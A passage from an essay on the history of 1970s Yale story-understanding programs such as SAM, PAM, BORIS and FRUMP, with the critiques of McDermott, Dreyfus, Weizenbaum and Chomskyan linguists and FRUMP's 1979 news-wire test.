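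The story jumps from the quick service to the large tip. In the script, the customer eats, asks for the check and receives it before leaving a tip, so SAM added these events to its record of the story, in the same chain as the events the text mentioned.

Once the chain was complete, SAM could answer a question by finding the right place in it. Lehnert explained that for "What happened when…?" questions, SAM started at the event in the question and printed the chain through the next event mentioned in the text. Asked what happened when the hostess gave John the menu, SAM replied that John read the menu, the waiter saw that John was at the table, and the waiter went to the table, although only the last of these events is in the story.

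To answer why a character did something ordinary, SAM used a small diagram of the script's goals. Eating was at the top. Below it, in order, were going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, and below those were minor steps such as getting a menu. SAM looked for the next goal one level up or, if there was none, the next goal on the same level. Asked why John went to the restaurant, SAM moved up to eating and answered, "So John could eat." Paying comes after the meal, so when asked why John paid, SAM moved to the next goal on the same level and answered, "So he could leave."

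A third rule kept SAM from answering too briefly. A program asked whether the waiter gave John a menu could answer just "no" and be correct. Lehnert's rule was to focus on details the script did not fix. Every customer in the script gets a menu, but the giver varies, so SAM treated the question as being about the giver and added that it was the hostess.

| Question | SAM's answer | Where the answer came from |
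|---|---|---|
| Did the waiter give John a menu? | No, the hostess gave John a menu. | The text |
| What did John eat? | Lobster. | The text for the lobster, the script for the eating |
| Who brought John the lobster? | The waiter brought John the lobster. | The script |
| Who paid the bill? | John. | The script |
| Why did John pay the bill? | So he could leave. | The script |

Lehnert printed ten questions in this session, and the answers to five of them come entirely from the script. Someone who had not read the story but knew that John had an uneventful meal in a restaurant could have answered those five just as well, so they would count for little in a partial-input test. But SAM's builders wanted to show that a program could supply what a story leaves out, and these answers do show that. The weakness is that the script supplied the same events whether or not there was any evidence for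 them.

In another of SAM's early stories, John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves. SAM's paraphrase explained that a waiter had not come to the table. The story gives no reason for John's anger, which could have been about the prices or the music. SAM's paraphrase included this detail because the program's script had a path in which neglect makes the customer angry.

Lehnert acknowledged some of SAM's limits in her 1975 paper. She divided the answers to "why" questions into four kinds and said that SAM had rules for only two. Her examples of the others included a man who sues a restaurant after his chair collapses, and the dropped hamburger described earlier. The sensible answers she printed for these were examples of what a person would say, but they were in the same format as SAM's own session, so a hasty reader could easily take them for the program's output.

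### What Lehnert later revealed about SAM

Lehnert had presented this work in June 1975 at *Theoretical Issues in Natural Language Processing*, a conference at MIT. It was her first conference talk. According to Lehnert, the Yale students had worked very hard in the weeks before to finish SAM, because Schank insisted on having a running program to talk about.

Nearly twenty years later, she reported that the program had one script and only the vocabulary needed for its "two or three stories". She said nobody had tested its question-answering rules on any questions except the ones presented. She also said that it used the words "lobster" and "hamburger" but contained no information about either except that it was food.

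The students had also adapted the stories to the program. They kept each story within the script, used a very small vocabulary, and phrased the sentences so that the analyser could process them. Lehnert called this reverse-engineering. The lobster session was a demonstration in the strictest sense, since the same people had written the program, the story and the questions.

Her most damaging remark was that, without the theory behind it, SAM could have been "a simple exercise in finite table lookup". A programmer could have produced the same printed session by storing the two or three stories with a list of questions and answers. The session is therefore not evidence that SAM used a script. The evidence for that process claim is the program itself and the rules Lehnert published. There was no evidence at that point for the performance claim, that SAM could answer questions about new restaurant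 stories, because nobody had tried SAM on any.

Lehnert did not think she and her colleagues had misled anyone. They had presented SAM as a prototype with serious limitations, she wrote, and no one at Yale took it for anything more. It was meant to show that a computer could use scripts at all, and several students had managed to combine their work into a program that was complicated for its time. She compared SAM to an amoeba that looked, at first glance, like a gifted conversationalist, and so was a failure only to someone who expected conversation.

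This defence is reasonable about what the builders believed, but less convincing about what outsiders could have known. Lehnert's 1975 paper introduced SAM as a program that could paraphrase, summarise and answer questions about "stories about eating out in a restaurant". A reader would not guess from this description that there were only two or three stories.

She was also critical that the programs never became robust enough to handle ordinary text. As a student she had heard that one must walk before one can run, and she later told her own students the same. Academics assumed that people in industry would make the programs robust, but she eventually realised that nobody was doing so. Her growing unease was one reason she welcomed the blind evaluations of the 1990s.

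### Later versions of SAM

Lehnert described SAM as it stood in June 1975. She noted in a footnote that Richard Cullingford's 1978 dissertation covered a version that "went far beyond" it.

By the end of 1975, SAM had grown to include scripts for riding a bus and taking the subway as well as for eating out. It used all three on a nine-sentence story in which John takes a bus to New York and then the subway to a restaurant called Leone's. A thief picks his pocket on the subway. John eats lasagna, finds that he can't pay, and has to wash dishes.

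SAM turned these nine sentences into a chain of 56 main events, with 39 further conditions and inferences attached. It also connected the theft with the unpaid bill. The restaurant script requires the customer to have money, and when John turned out to have none, SAM checked earlier in the story and found that the thief had taken it. This is better evidence of reading than the lobster answers, because the explanation came from a different script and depended on an event in this particular story. SAM took about eight minutes on a computer running nothing else.

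Cullingford's version read stories written like newspaper reports, about subjects such as car accidents and state visits. *Understanding Connected Text* gives an example in which Enver Hoxha, the leader of Albania, and his wife arrive in Peking at China's invitation. The word "invitation" made SAM select a script for visits by important people, in which a guest travels to the host's country, officials welcome him, and talks follow. The next sentence of the story says that the foreign minister welcomed "the Albanian party" at the airport. Because the script predicted a welcome for the guests, SAM interpreted the party as the Hoxhas and not a political party. When asked how they got to China, SAM answered that they flew, which it had inferred from the mention of the airport.

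In another report, a car hits a tree, the passenger dies, and an ambulance takes the driver, Frank Miller, to a hospital, which treats and releases him. SAM's output described Miller as slightly injured. The report doesn't mention an injury, but this is a good inference.

These stories were harder than the lobster dinner and less obviously written to suit the program. Even so, SAM could read them only because someone had already defined the words and given it a script for state visits or car accidents. Schank, Lebowitz and Birnbaum described this as one of SAM's major problems in *An Integrated Understander*, a 1980 paper on a new kind of analyser. An unfamiliar word, subject or sentence structure "could, and often would, throw things into disarray". They wrote that SAM could in principle respond to text it was unprepared for, "although in practice this did not happen very often!"

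New words were particularly hard to add to ELI because each word's definition was in effect a small program. Anyone who wanted to use ELI on a new subject had to write many of these from scratch. Schank and colleagues reported that students often found it simpler to write a special-purpose analyser. One of these students, Richard Granger, eased the problem with an addition called FOUL-UP, which guessed the meanings of unknown words from context. DeJong took another approach with FRUMP, which skipped most words and looked only for a few expected facts.

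### PAM and TALE-SPIN

Scripts can't explain an action that isn't part of a routine. Robert Wilensky, another of Schank's students, wrote PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) in the late 1970s to explain such actions by working out what the characters wanted.

Dyer illustrates the method with a story in which Willa is hungry, picks up a Michelin guide and gets into her car. A script-based program would need a script for hungry people who consult restaurant guides and drive off. PAM instead combined the general facts that eating satisfies hunger, that going to a restaurant is one way to eat, that a Michelin guide tells people where restaurants are, and that driving is one way to get to them. PAM treated an action as explained once it found a plan that included the action and served one of the character's goals. This also limited the number of inferences, since PAM could ignore any that didn't connect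 an action with a plan or goal.

In the best-known PAM story, John wants money. He gets a gun, walks into a liquor store and tells the owner he wants some money, and the owner gives it to him. The story doesn't use the words "rob" or "threaten", but PAM answered that John got the gun because he wanted to rob the store, and that the owner handed over the money because he didn't want to get hurt. It could also retell the story from either man's point of view.

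These answers depend on reasoning about motives, which SAM's restaurant script mostly lacked, but they don't show how often PAM succeeded. Dyer's account doesn't include the number of texts PAM read, and both of these stories look as if they were written to illustrate the method. They are a few sentences long, and almost every sentence supplies a goal or a step in a plan, whereas an ordinary magazine story would contain much else.

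James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, from 1976, used similar knowledge to write stories rather than read them. A user chose some characters, usually talking animals, and gave one of them a problem such as hunger. TALE-SPIN then worked out what the character would do about it and how the other characters would respond, continuing until the problem was solved or the character had no options left.

Meehan published some of TALE-SPIN's failures, and they became better known than its successes. In one, an ant called Henry slips and falls into a river, and the story ends with gravity drowning. TALE-SPIN represented falling as gravity moving someone. It also had a rule that anyone who moves a thing to a place ends up there too, as a person does when carrying a box into a room. Gravity therefore ended up in the river, and it drowned because it had no legs, no wings and no friends to pull it out.

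In another story, Joe Bear is hungry and asks Irving Bird where to find honey. Irving will tell him in exchange for a worm. Joe doesn't know where any worms are, so he asks Irving, who will tell him in exchange for a worm. The program had no rule to stop a character from taking up a goal it was already pursuing.

A story generator doesn't have to read unseen text, so these failures don't show how well a program could read. They did help to identify missing knowledge. Each bad story followed correctly from the rules, and Meehan could trace it to a missing fact so obvious that nobody had thought to write it down. The builders of SAM and PAM were less likely to discover such gaps, because they knew what was in their stories and could supply the knowledge in advance.

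### BORIS

Michael Dyer's BORIS was the most ambitious of the Yale story readers. Lehnert supervised the project, and Dyer presented it in his 1982 dissertation, which was published as a book in 1983. He wrote that BORIS was meant to understand "just a few very complicated stories as deeply as possible".

One of the stories, *DIVORCE-1*, is about five paragraphs long. Richard receives a letter from Paul, an old friend who once lent him money. Paul's wife Sarah wants a divorce and most of what he owns, and Paul hopes for a favour from Richard, the only lawyer he knows. They arrange to have lunch. On the way, Richard nearly hits an old man with his car, and he gets drunk to calm his nerves. He spills coffee on Paul and drives him home to change, and they find Sarah there in bed with another man. With Richard as a witness, Sarah's case is ruined.

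BORIS had to combine several kinds of knowledge to follow this story. It inferred that the letter is from Paul, that Richard is the lawyer, and that Sarah is having an affair, none of which the story states. It answered that Paul was a teacher, although the text mentions only his salary from the state school system. When asked why Richard congratulated Paul, it answered that Paul had won the divorce case.

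Dyer also gave BORIS structures that represented the point of a story, usually a mistake in planning. He illustrated this with the proverb about closing the barn door after the horse has gone. The proverb fits a farmer who loses a horse, and also a university department that offers a graduate student better facilities only after another university has admitted him and he has decided to leave. A program that stored both stories under the same mistake could recognise what they have in common, even though they share no characters, places or events.

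BORIS could detect some false assumptions in questions too. In a second story, *DIVORCE-2*, the lawyer David represents George. When asked why George wrote to his wife, Ann, BORIS replied that it was David who had written to her.

Despite this depth, BORIS had a very narrow range. Its vocabulary was about 300 words, and Dyer said he had made little effort to add words beyond those needed for the two divorce stories and the program's answers. His appendix prints three stories, the third about a kidnapping. BORIS took about 20 minutes to read *DIVORCE-2* and answer around 30 questions.

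Dyer knew that critics might call a program ad hoc if it could read only one story, so he offered a second story, *DIVORCE-2*, as evidence that BORIS was more general. It has many of the same elements as the first, including a spilled drink, an unfaithful wife, an old debt and a lawyer friend, but in a different order, and the husband loses in court. This was a better test than SAM had faced in June 1975, because it showed that BORIS could reuse much of its knowledge.

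*DIVORCE-2* was still not a test on unseen text. Dyer remarked on how difficult it was to make up stories that used exactly the same knowledge in interestingly different ways, so the story was evidently composed with the program's abilities in mind. He first wrote that BORIS read *DIVORCE-2* without needing any knowledge beyond what it had for *DIVORCE-1*. Two pages later, he wrote that "it was necessary to add some knowledge and processing rules" before BORIS could handle the story, which he attributed to some new material in it. The second statement is more specific. If it is right, BORIS failed on *DIVORCE-2* until its builders changed the program.

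The comparison with people has a similar limitation. Dyer's group asked people to read the stories, answer questions about them and recall them two weeks later, then used the results to decide how to design BORIS. When BORIS answered as these readers had, the match showed that the designers had managed to copy them. To test whether BORIS read like a person, the group would have needed a new story and new readers.

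Dyer acknowledged that a dissertation writer emphasises what worked, while the programmer keeps a mental map of where the system is fragile and where it fails outright. He thought this map was the most valuable product of the work, because researchers could use it to decide what to study next. But he didn't publish a count of BORIS's failures, so readers could judge the program only by its successes.

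### Scripts in human memory

While these programs were being built, psychologists were testing whether people have scripts. In the 1979 experiments mentioned earlier, Bower, Black and Turner asked students to list what usually happens when someone goes to a restaurant, attends a lecture or visits a doctor. The students largely agreed on the events and their order. The researchers also had people read short stories about such activities that left out some of the usual events. When their memory was tested later, people often remembered reading events that had not been in the text.

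SAM treated stories in a similar way, putting the unstated meal into the same chain as the stated tip. The experiments therefore gave some support to Schank and Abelson's theory that people use stored sequences of events to understand and remember stories.

The experiments didn't show that SAM was good at reading. The participants were people who could already read and had thousands of other pieces of knowledge to draw on. Even if they used a restaurant script, a program with the same script wouldn't necessarily be able to do what they did. In a reading test, the errors that supported the theory would count against a program, because they involved reporting events that weren't in the text.

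Although BORIS could read hardly anything, it was useful to psychology because it led to a prediction about people. It interpreted questions with the same procedures it used for stories, and Dyer's group noticed that a question could change the program's record of the story. Psychologists already knew of a similar effect in eyewitnesses, whose memories can change when an interviewer's question contains new details. The Yale group had not planned this behavior, and its members went on to study the effect in people who had read stories.

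In one result that went against the theory, Bower, Black and Turner's participants confused stories about visits to the doctor with stories about visits to the dentist. Schank acknowledged that this was a problem, because people who stored the stories under separate doctor and dentist scripts would have no reason to mix them up. He considered a more general script for all health professionals, but that would be an abstraction, and he had always thought of scripts as records of specific experience.

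Schank proposed instead that memory consists of smaller pieces that different situations share, so that the same knowledge of waiting rooms serves for both doctors and dentists. He called the structures that combine these pieces memory organization packets, or MOPs, and Dyer used them in BORIS. Schank explained that the problem had never come up while his students were working on SAM because their programs had not been "in the habit of actually remembering very much at all", so they had no earlier stories to confuse with the one they were reading.

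## Critics inside and outside the field, 1975–1979

The psychologists who tested scripts on people took the theory seriously and looked for its errors. Other critics in the late 1970s had more basic doubts. One AI researcher thought his colleagues were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. Two followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky denied that the programs explained anything about language. Weizenbaum and a philosopher at Berkeley argued that understanding stories about people draws on the experience of living a human life, which a program doesn't have.

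### Wishful mnemonics

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher then at MIT, wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that his field was on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He accepted that AI had to explore weird ideas to make progress, but thought it had lost the self-discipline this required. He also admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing, as Paine (2009) points out in a blog post of the same title.

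One of these mistakes was the *wishful mnemonic*. A mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code does. A procedure called UNDERSTAND runs exactly as it would under any other name. McDermott called a name wishful if it described what the programmer hoped the code would do. He wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

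Another of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the 1950s. He suggested it should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

By this standard, the Yale group's program names were mixed. "Script Applier Mechanism" is a sober description of SAM. "Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program" refers to three mental abilities, and FRUMP's builder often put "understand" in quotation marks.

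### Renaming a restaurant script

The renaming test is easy to try on a script. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reprints a compact version of Schank's restaurant script. Here are four of its steps, with meaningless labels alongside. The brackets list the actor first, then the thing involved, then the recipient if there is one.

| Step in the script | The same step renamed |
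|---|---|
| ATRANS: receive food | A1 (R2, K1, R1) |
| INGEST: eat food | A2 (R1, K1) |
| MTRANS: ask for check | A3 (R1, K2, R2) |
| ATRANS: give tip to waitress | A1 (R1, K3, R2) |

If the programmer also changes the dictionary so that the program translates "ate" into A2 and A2 back into "ate", the program will run as before. It will match "John left a large tip" to the fourth step and add the second step if the story skipped it. The test is therefore irrelevant to the performance claim.

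Part of the process claim also holds. The renamed script still stores events in order, and the same R1 who receives K1 in the first step does A2 with it in the second. So it is fair to say that the program fills gaps in a sequence with the right participants.

But nothing in the right-hand column shows that A2 is eating. With a different dictionary, the same four steps could describe a customer at an ice-skate hire shop who receives the skates, wears them, asks for the bill and tips the assistant.

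A programmer can rule out the skates by adding rules. One rule might be that K1 no longer exists after A2, which is true of food but not of skates. Another might be that A2 lowers a quantity that had been driving R1 to look for things like K1. Each rule makes the name INGEST a little more justified. Schank had similarly written that an act meant nothing in his system beyond its inferences. His notation also restricted what could fill each slot. According to the survey *Conceptual dependency and its descendants*, the actor of a PTRANS had to be a human or another animate object. But "human" is also a label that the programmer has to justify in the same way.

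SAM's nouns do worst on the renaming test. Nearly twenty years later, Lehnert admitted that the program held no information about lobster except that it was food, which is in effect the result of such a test. Anyone with the code could have run one in 1975. The test helps readers judge which descriptions the code justifies, but it doesn't measure how many new stories the program can handle.

The internal numbers in a system that learns from text have no names, so there is little to rename. People can still choose wishful names when they describe such a system from outside, and Mitchell argues that they also give benchmarks wishful names.

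### The missing second version

McDermott also complained that researchers reported unfinished programs. His paper includes a mock history of a researcher who writes version I of a program, finds out what is wrong with it, and then behaves as if version II were already written. This practice holds up later research. Readers think the problem has been solved, so there is little credit in solving it again, but anyone who tries to build on version II will find that it doesn't exist. McDermott wanted researchers to publish careful accounts of their failures instead.

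Readers can check this complaint against what researchers later built. It is only partly fair to SAM, because Cullingford wrote a much more capable version. It fits the 1975 paper better, because in it Lehnert printed sensible answers about a dropped hamburger, though no program had produced them. It also fits the general belief at Yale that people in industry would make the programs robust. The public can use many of today's language models, so it is harder for their builders to describe a version that doesn't exist.

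McDermott wrote that most AI researchers were responsible people, but that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper". He also expected that other fields had faults as serious as AI's.

### Did the programs explain anything about language?

McDermott wanted his colleagues to do AI better, but Dresher and Hornstein (1976) argued in *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence to the scientific study of language* that it was the wrong kind of inquiry. Their 78-page critique in *Cognition* covered the work of Schank, Terry Winograd, Marvin Minsky and others. They maintained that the AI work of the time did not address the essential questions about language, and that its principles gave no basis for claiming that people's minds work as the programs do.

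A well-known kind of example from Chomsky illustrates what they thought was missing. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front: "Is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first "is" would be simpler, but that gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", and children don't seem to try it. For linguists in Chomsky's tradition, an explanation would identify principles that children bring to language and that exclude the simpler rule. The same principles should also explain why human languages are alike in some ways and why many conceivable languages don't exist.

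SAM contributes nothing to this, because its analyser had to handle only the sentences in its stories. Its builders could also have written an analyser for a language that formed questions in the impossible way.

The AI researchers used a different kind of example. In a story by Charniak, Penny and Janet are shopping for Jack's birthday. Janet chooses a kite, and Penny warns her that Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. "It" must mean the new kite, although a rule that picks the last kite mentioned would choose Jack's old one. To see this, a reader has to know that people return new purchases to shops. Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT wanted to explain how a reader stores that knowledge and finds it at the right moment, a question that a theory of which sentences are grammatical doesn't answer. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* presented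 AI as a new style of thinking about cognition.

Schank and Wilensky replied to Dresher and Hornstein in *Cognition* in 1977. Schank was trying to explain how people understand what they read, and he thought meaning had to guide the analysis of a sentence from the start. Critics took this to mean he didn't believe in syntax. He said his programs did use syntactic information, but as part of rules driven by meaning.

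In a reply published the same year, Winograd argued that generative linguistics and the computational study of language were separate paradigms, each with its own questions, and that his critics had mistaken the assumptions of one for the definition of science. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he hoped that researchers would eventually describe the mechanisms of language in enough detail to show "a verifiable fit" with many aspects of human performance. He also wrote that researchers were "nowhere near" explaining language processing as a whole.

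The two sides were largely asking different questions, but the complaint about psychology still stands. Schank made claims about people without the psychological evidence to support them, and a running program was no substitute for that evidence.

The linguists had a similar difficulty. Dreyfus cites Chomsky's statement that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer", and other passages where Chomsky seems to treat the grammar as part of what produces speech. A grammar competes with a theory of reading only if it plays a part in producing speech, and in that case it needs psychological evidence as much as scripts do.

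No score on a story test could show whether these programs explained language. The claim about psychology could be tested, but only on people, and experiments by Bower, Black and Turner gave scripts some support three years later.

Much of the objection also applies to language models. A model that writes flawless English after training on far more text than any child hears doesn't show how children learn the language from so much less. But researchers can train a model on only as much text as a child hears and see which mistakes it makes. They could not run this test on SAM, because its builders wrote its rules.

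### Weizenbaum's dinner invitation

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum criticized Schank by name. He accepted that Schank's methods might produce a structure corresponding to the meaning of the question "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" But the speaker could be a shy young man who is desperate for love. Weizenbaum argued that a computer cannot fully understand the question in that sense, because it cannot understand loneliness.

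Conceptual dependency would represent the question as an MTRANS from one person to another, proposing that they go somewhere and INGEST food. It would represent a salesman's invitation to a client the same way. A programmer could add a rule that lonely people seek company, as Wilensky did for hungry people and restaurants. The program could then explain that the young man asked because he was lonely.

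That answer might have been good enough by the standard Weizenbaum proposed in 1967, which was to judge understanding by its purpose. His 1976 objection depends instead on how the listener comes to know something. A woman who has never met the young man doesn't know his history, but unlike a program with the rule, she has probably been lonely herself.

Putting questions to a program therefore can't test the objection, because critics can raise it again after any correct answer. Schank seems to have accepted much of the objection. Kirkus Reviews (1984), discussing his book *The Cognitive Computer*, reported that he freely said no machine would ever achieve truly human "empathy" and that he was aiming for what he called "cognitive understanding". This was eight years later and was not presented as an answer to Weizenbaum, but it suggests that they disagreed less about what computers could do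 than about how much of it deserved to be called "understanding".

Dreyfus thought Weizenbaum had conceded too much. Weizenbaum saw no limit in principle to computer intelligence and relied instead on the moral claim that people should not give computers tasks that require wisdom. Dreyfus considered loneliness too special a case, arguing that even the plain meaning of a dinner invitation depends on concerns the speaker and listener share. In the 1960s, Weizenbaum himself had stressed the role of context.

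*The Limits of Computation* returns to Weizenbaum's book to discuss ChatGPT, and his objection applies to language models with little change. These models can readily suggest that the young man is lonely because they have learned from many descriptions of loneliness, but Weizenbaum's point was that a description of loneliness is not the same as having been lonely.

### Dreyfus and the waitress's clothes

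Dreyfus had criticised AI since 1965. He discussed scripts in a long introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*, which the 1992 edition reprints. He objected to the claim that a program with rules for a restaurant "game" could understand stories about real restaurants. He had no objection to writing such rules, which simplify restaurants as *Monopoly* simplifies the property business.

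He began with the primitive acts, arguing that even PTRANS, a seemingly plain change of location, needs interpretation. A man might stand still in a lift that is rising through a moving ocean liner, or just sit on deck, while the earth carries him around the sun. Whether he has PTRANSed depends on why someone is asking.

Dreyfus then asked what Schank's restaurant script leaves out. Schank could add paths for a dish that has run out or a bill that is wrong, but a noisy jukebox or a swarm of flies could also spoil the meal. Dreyfus took another example from the film *Annie Hall*, in which a man's girlfriend asks for white bread and mayonnaise with her pastrami at a New York delicatessen. He argued that people cope with all of this because eating out is continuous with the rest of their lives.

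Schank answered that stories usually mention anything out of the ordinary, so a program can use the script until the text departs from it. Dreyfus replied that this relies on the author, who understands restaurants and has already decided what is unusual enough to mention.

Choosing a script raises a similar problem, because people also enter restaurants to make a phone call, repair equipment, look for change for the meter, plant a bomb or collect money for the Mafia. Schank proposed marking the restaurant script so that a delivery would not trigger it, but Dreyfus doubted that anyone could rule out every such visit this way.

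Dreyfus's best-known challenge was a set of simple questions. When the waitress came to the table, was she wearing clothes? Did she walk forwards or backwards? Did the customer eat with his mouth or his ear? If a program answered "I don't know", he wrote, we would feel that its correct answers had been "tricks or lucky guesses".

That goes too far. SAM's answers came from its script, not from luck, and a gap in its knowledge doesn't show that it knew nothing else. The questions do show how narrow that knowledge was. The printed script, for example, doesn't mention clothes. Such questions were easy to ask, though by Lehnert's account nobody had tried any like them on the June 1975 version.

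A programmer could add that waitresses wear clothes and walk forwards, but Dreyfus argued that such additions would never be enough. He used the kite story as an example. Suppose the program has the rule that a person who owns something doesn't want another one like it. The rule is wrong for cookies, marbles and dollar bills. A programmer can list these as exceptions, but the exceptions have exceptions. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for a normal child, though perhaps not for a marble fanatic. Every rule about what is normal holds only if everything else is equal, and he thought nobody could spell out what "everything else is equal" means without starting an infinite regress.

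Goldstein and Papert had written that the text must supply the exceptions, but Dreyfus pointed out that it often leaves them out. For example, if Janet had been buying marbles, the story would not have mentioned that children like having more than one.

AI researchers could also reply that people cope with these cases, so people must have the knowledge stored somehow. Dreyfus denied that it had to be stored as facts. Swimmers practise until the right movements come, without a written description of their muscles, and Dreyfus thought people learn how to behave in shops and restaurants in much the same way.

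He openly acknowledged a weakness in his case. Once he stated a fact as an example of what a program could not represent, someone could put that fact into a program. The regress also proves less than he wanted. No finite list of rules will cover every case, but a program with a good list might still be right about most stories, and only testing can show how often.

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, came closest to testing the "add more knowledge" reply. Over the following decades, its staff entered millions of everyday facts and rules by hand without producing a program that could read stories in general. This fits Dreyfus's prediction, although it doesn't prove that the list of facts needed is endless.

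Schank hoped to avoid hand-coding by building a program that learned as a child does, though he thought this might not be possible until robots had hands and eyes. In 1979 Dreyfus called this an evasion, because children learn details against a background of bodily skills. By 1992 he was friendlier to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of rules written by their designers and so don't need the endless list. He still thought a network would need something like a human body and upbringing to generalise as people do.

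Current language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can answer all three questions about the restaurant. Nobody listed the answers for them, which fits Dreyfus's view that hand-written rules were the wrong approach. But they learned this without eating or walking, so much of what he called know-how can evidently be learned from text, at least for answering questions. His remaining claim is that a system without human experience will generalise differently from people. This can be tested by altering the stories, for example by changing a small practical detail that affects what a diner would do.

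## FRUMP reads a live news wire, 1978–1991

Dreyfus's examples could not show how often a program with a good list of rules would interpret ordinary text correctly. Most language programs of the 1970s could not process ordinary text because, as DeJong complained, they handled little beyond their own examples. He called them "signposts pointing along research directions never again followed" and didn't think that adding vocabulary and knowledge would fix the problem, because their organisation stopped them from growing.

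SAM, a program from the same laboratory as FRUMP, tried to account for every event in a story, so its scripts were long, and it failed on stories that departed from them. It might have to check every script it had to find the right one, which was practical with half a dozen scripts but would not be with hundreds. It could take a quarter of an hour to read one paragraph.

DeJong's program FRUMP skimmed each story on the United Press International wire for a few facts. It usually took less than 20 seconds of computer time per story, so it had no trouble keeping up with the wire. By 1979 it had 48 sketchy scripts, for events such as earthquakes, kidnappings, strikes and breaks in diplomatic relations.

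### What a sketchy script contained

The sketchy script for a demonstration listed only six events: the demonstrators arrive, they march, the police arrive, the demonstrators tell the target of the protest their views, they attack the target, and they attack the police. DeJong wrote each event in conceptual dependency, with blanks for the demonstrators, the target and the place. Some scripts also included the likely consequences of events. In the kidnapping script, if the family pays the ransom, the kidnappers will probably release the victim, though they may keep holding him or even kill him.

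FRUMP searched a story for the events in the script and ignored everything else. An unknown word or a tangled clause therefore caused no problem unless it contained one of the facts FRUMP was searching for. But FRUMP often failed to detect when the words it skipped changed the meaning of the words it read.

DeJong estimated that only about half the stories on the wire were "scripty", meaning that someone could anticipate their important events. A story about a vote in the legislature wasn't scripty, because the most important fact is the bill's subject, which could be anything from a defence treaty to the number of rat hairs allowed in a jar of peanut butter. FRUMP couldn't handle editorials either, since a persuasive argument usually depends on a point the reader hasn't thought of. It also couldn't handle human-interest stories, such as one about Hero Zzyzzx, the last person in the Madison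 telephone book, who put up with calls from drunks and insomniacs because he sometimes met young women that way.

### Predicting and checking

A conventional program analysed a sentence first and then passed the result to a separate part that drew inferences. DeJong objected that the first part had to choose between meanings without the knowledge it needed to choose well. The verb "fire" means something different when soldiers fire mortars, potters fire clay pots and bosses fire employees, but the grammar is much the same. A program that has identified a story as being about a battle between Israel and Syria can predict that soldiers from one side will shoot at a target belonging to the other.

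He therefore divided FRUMP differently, into two modules. The PREDICTOR used the script to work out what kind of fact might come next, and the SUBSTANTIATOR looked for words that would supply it. The PREDICTOR then updated its expectations and made another request.

DeJong printed a trace of this loop for a report on a grand jury's indictment of a man named Serez for killing a policeman. The murder script was already active, so the predictor predicted a death. The substantiator searched for a word that could describe one and found "slaying", which the dictionary defined as a change in someone's health to −10, the value for death. The predictor required a human victim. The substantiator used a grammatical rule for words like "slaying" to look for the victim in the phrase after "of", and found a police officer.

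The script also called for a cause of death. FRUMP interpreted the word "shot" as a bullet leaving a gun. Because the verb was passive, the substantiator looked for the gunman after the word "by" and found Serez. The predictor required the bullet to go towards the person who had died. The substantiator found the name Govel, with the title "Officer", where the victim's name should be, so FRUMP recorded Govel as the dead policeman's name. It then checked "quell" and "dispute", but neither could lead to an event in the script. Its summary correctly reported that Serez had murdered Govel and that police had arrested and charged him.

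If the text didn't supply a fact, the substantiator could infer it. The sentence "Vance flew to South Africa" gives no starting point, so FRUMP filled in his home country. It gave each fact a certainty score, usually 10 for one found in the text and less for one it inferred.

### Choosing the script

FRUMP needed a script before the loop could begin. If it found none in a story's first paragraph, it abandoned the story. DeJong gave it three ways to find a script, which he illustrated with three reports of a bank robber's arrest.

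In the first report, police arrested John Doe after he held up a bank. One sense of the word "arrest" refers to the whole arrest script, so FRUMP could open that script at once. DeJong called this *explicit reference*. He emphasised that the trigger was a sense of a word, not the word itself, so a story in which Billy has an accident and needs to change his trousers should not open the script for vehicle accidents.

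The second report describes the robbery and then says of the robber, "He was caught only minutes later". "Caught" is too vague to select a script by itself, but the robbery script could open the arrest script by *implicit reference*, because robberies often lead to arrests. FRUMP stored such connections in larger structures called issue skeletons, one of which connected natural disasters with relief efforts. It also checked that the participants matched. If Frank Doe shoots his brother and the police charge Celia Baker with murder, the person charged isn't the shooter, and DeJong thought FRUMP should then drop the connection.

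In the third report, the police "apprehended" a suspect and took him to the station. No word named the arrest script, so FRUMP had to identify it by recognising an event central to an arrest. DeJong called this *event-induced activation*. It was the most common method and the hardest to program.

His example of the difficulty was "The ground trembled." Neither "ground" nor "trembled" alone should open the earthquake script, because fog can cover the ground and hands can tremble. FRUMP followed the branches of a tree, checking first the kind of act, then the thing that moved, and later what moved it and how. If a geological force moved the ground back and forth, FRUMP opened the earthquake script. If one country moved troops into another, it opened the script for fighting. Each new script added a branch to the tree, but FRUMP did not have to check every script, so selection would slow only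 slightly as the number grew.

This worked well on a story that the Chilean government had "seized operational and financial control" of the American interest in a copper mine. The story didn't use the word "nationalize", but FRUMP identified a transfer of economic control from one country to another and reported that Chile had nationalised an American mine.

The method also relied on shortcuts. To understand "New York City shook yesterday", FRUMP had to treat a city as ground and assume that a geological force was responsible. The same shortcuts probably help explain why it famously mistook the headline about the Pope's death for a report of an earthquake, since the headline mentioned a hemisphere, which is also a location.

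### One day on the wire

DeJong printed FRUMP's output for fourteen stories from the wire. This was a better demonstration than SAM's lobster dinner story, because journalists had written the wire stories without FRUMP in mind. But he chose which outputs to print, so they could not show how often FRUMP succeeded.

FRUMP ran continuously for 24 hours on April 5, 1979, and received 368 items from the news wire. Of these, 100 were not news stories, and another 147 were not "scripty", meaning that a program of this kind could not handle them even in principle. Of the remaining 121 stories, FRUMP had a suitable script for 29 and processed 11 of those 29 correctly.

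| Compared with | Number of stories | Share that FRUMP got right |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the wire | 368 | 3% |
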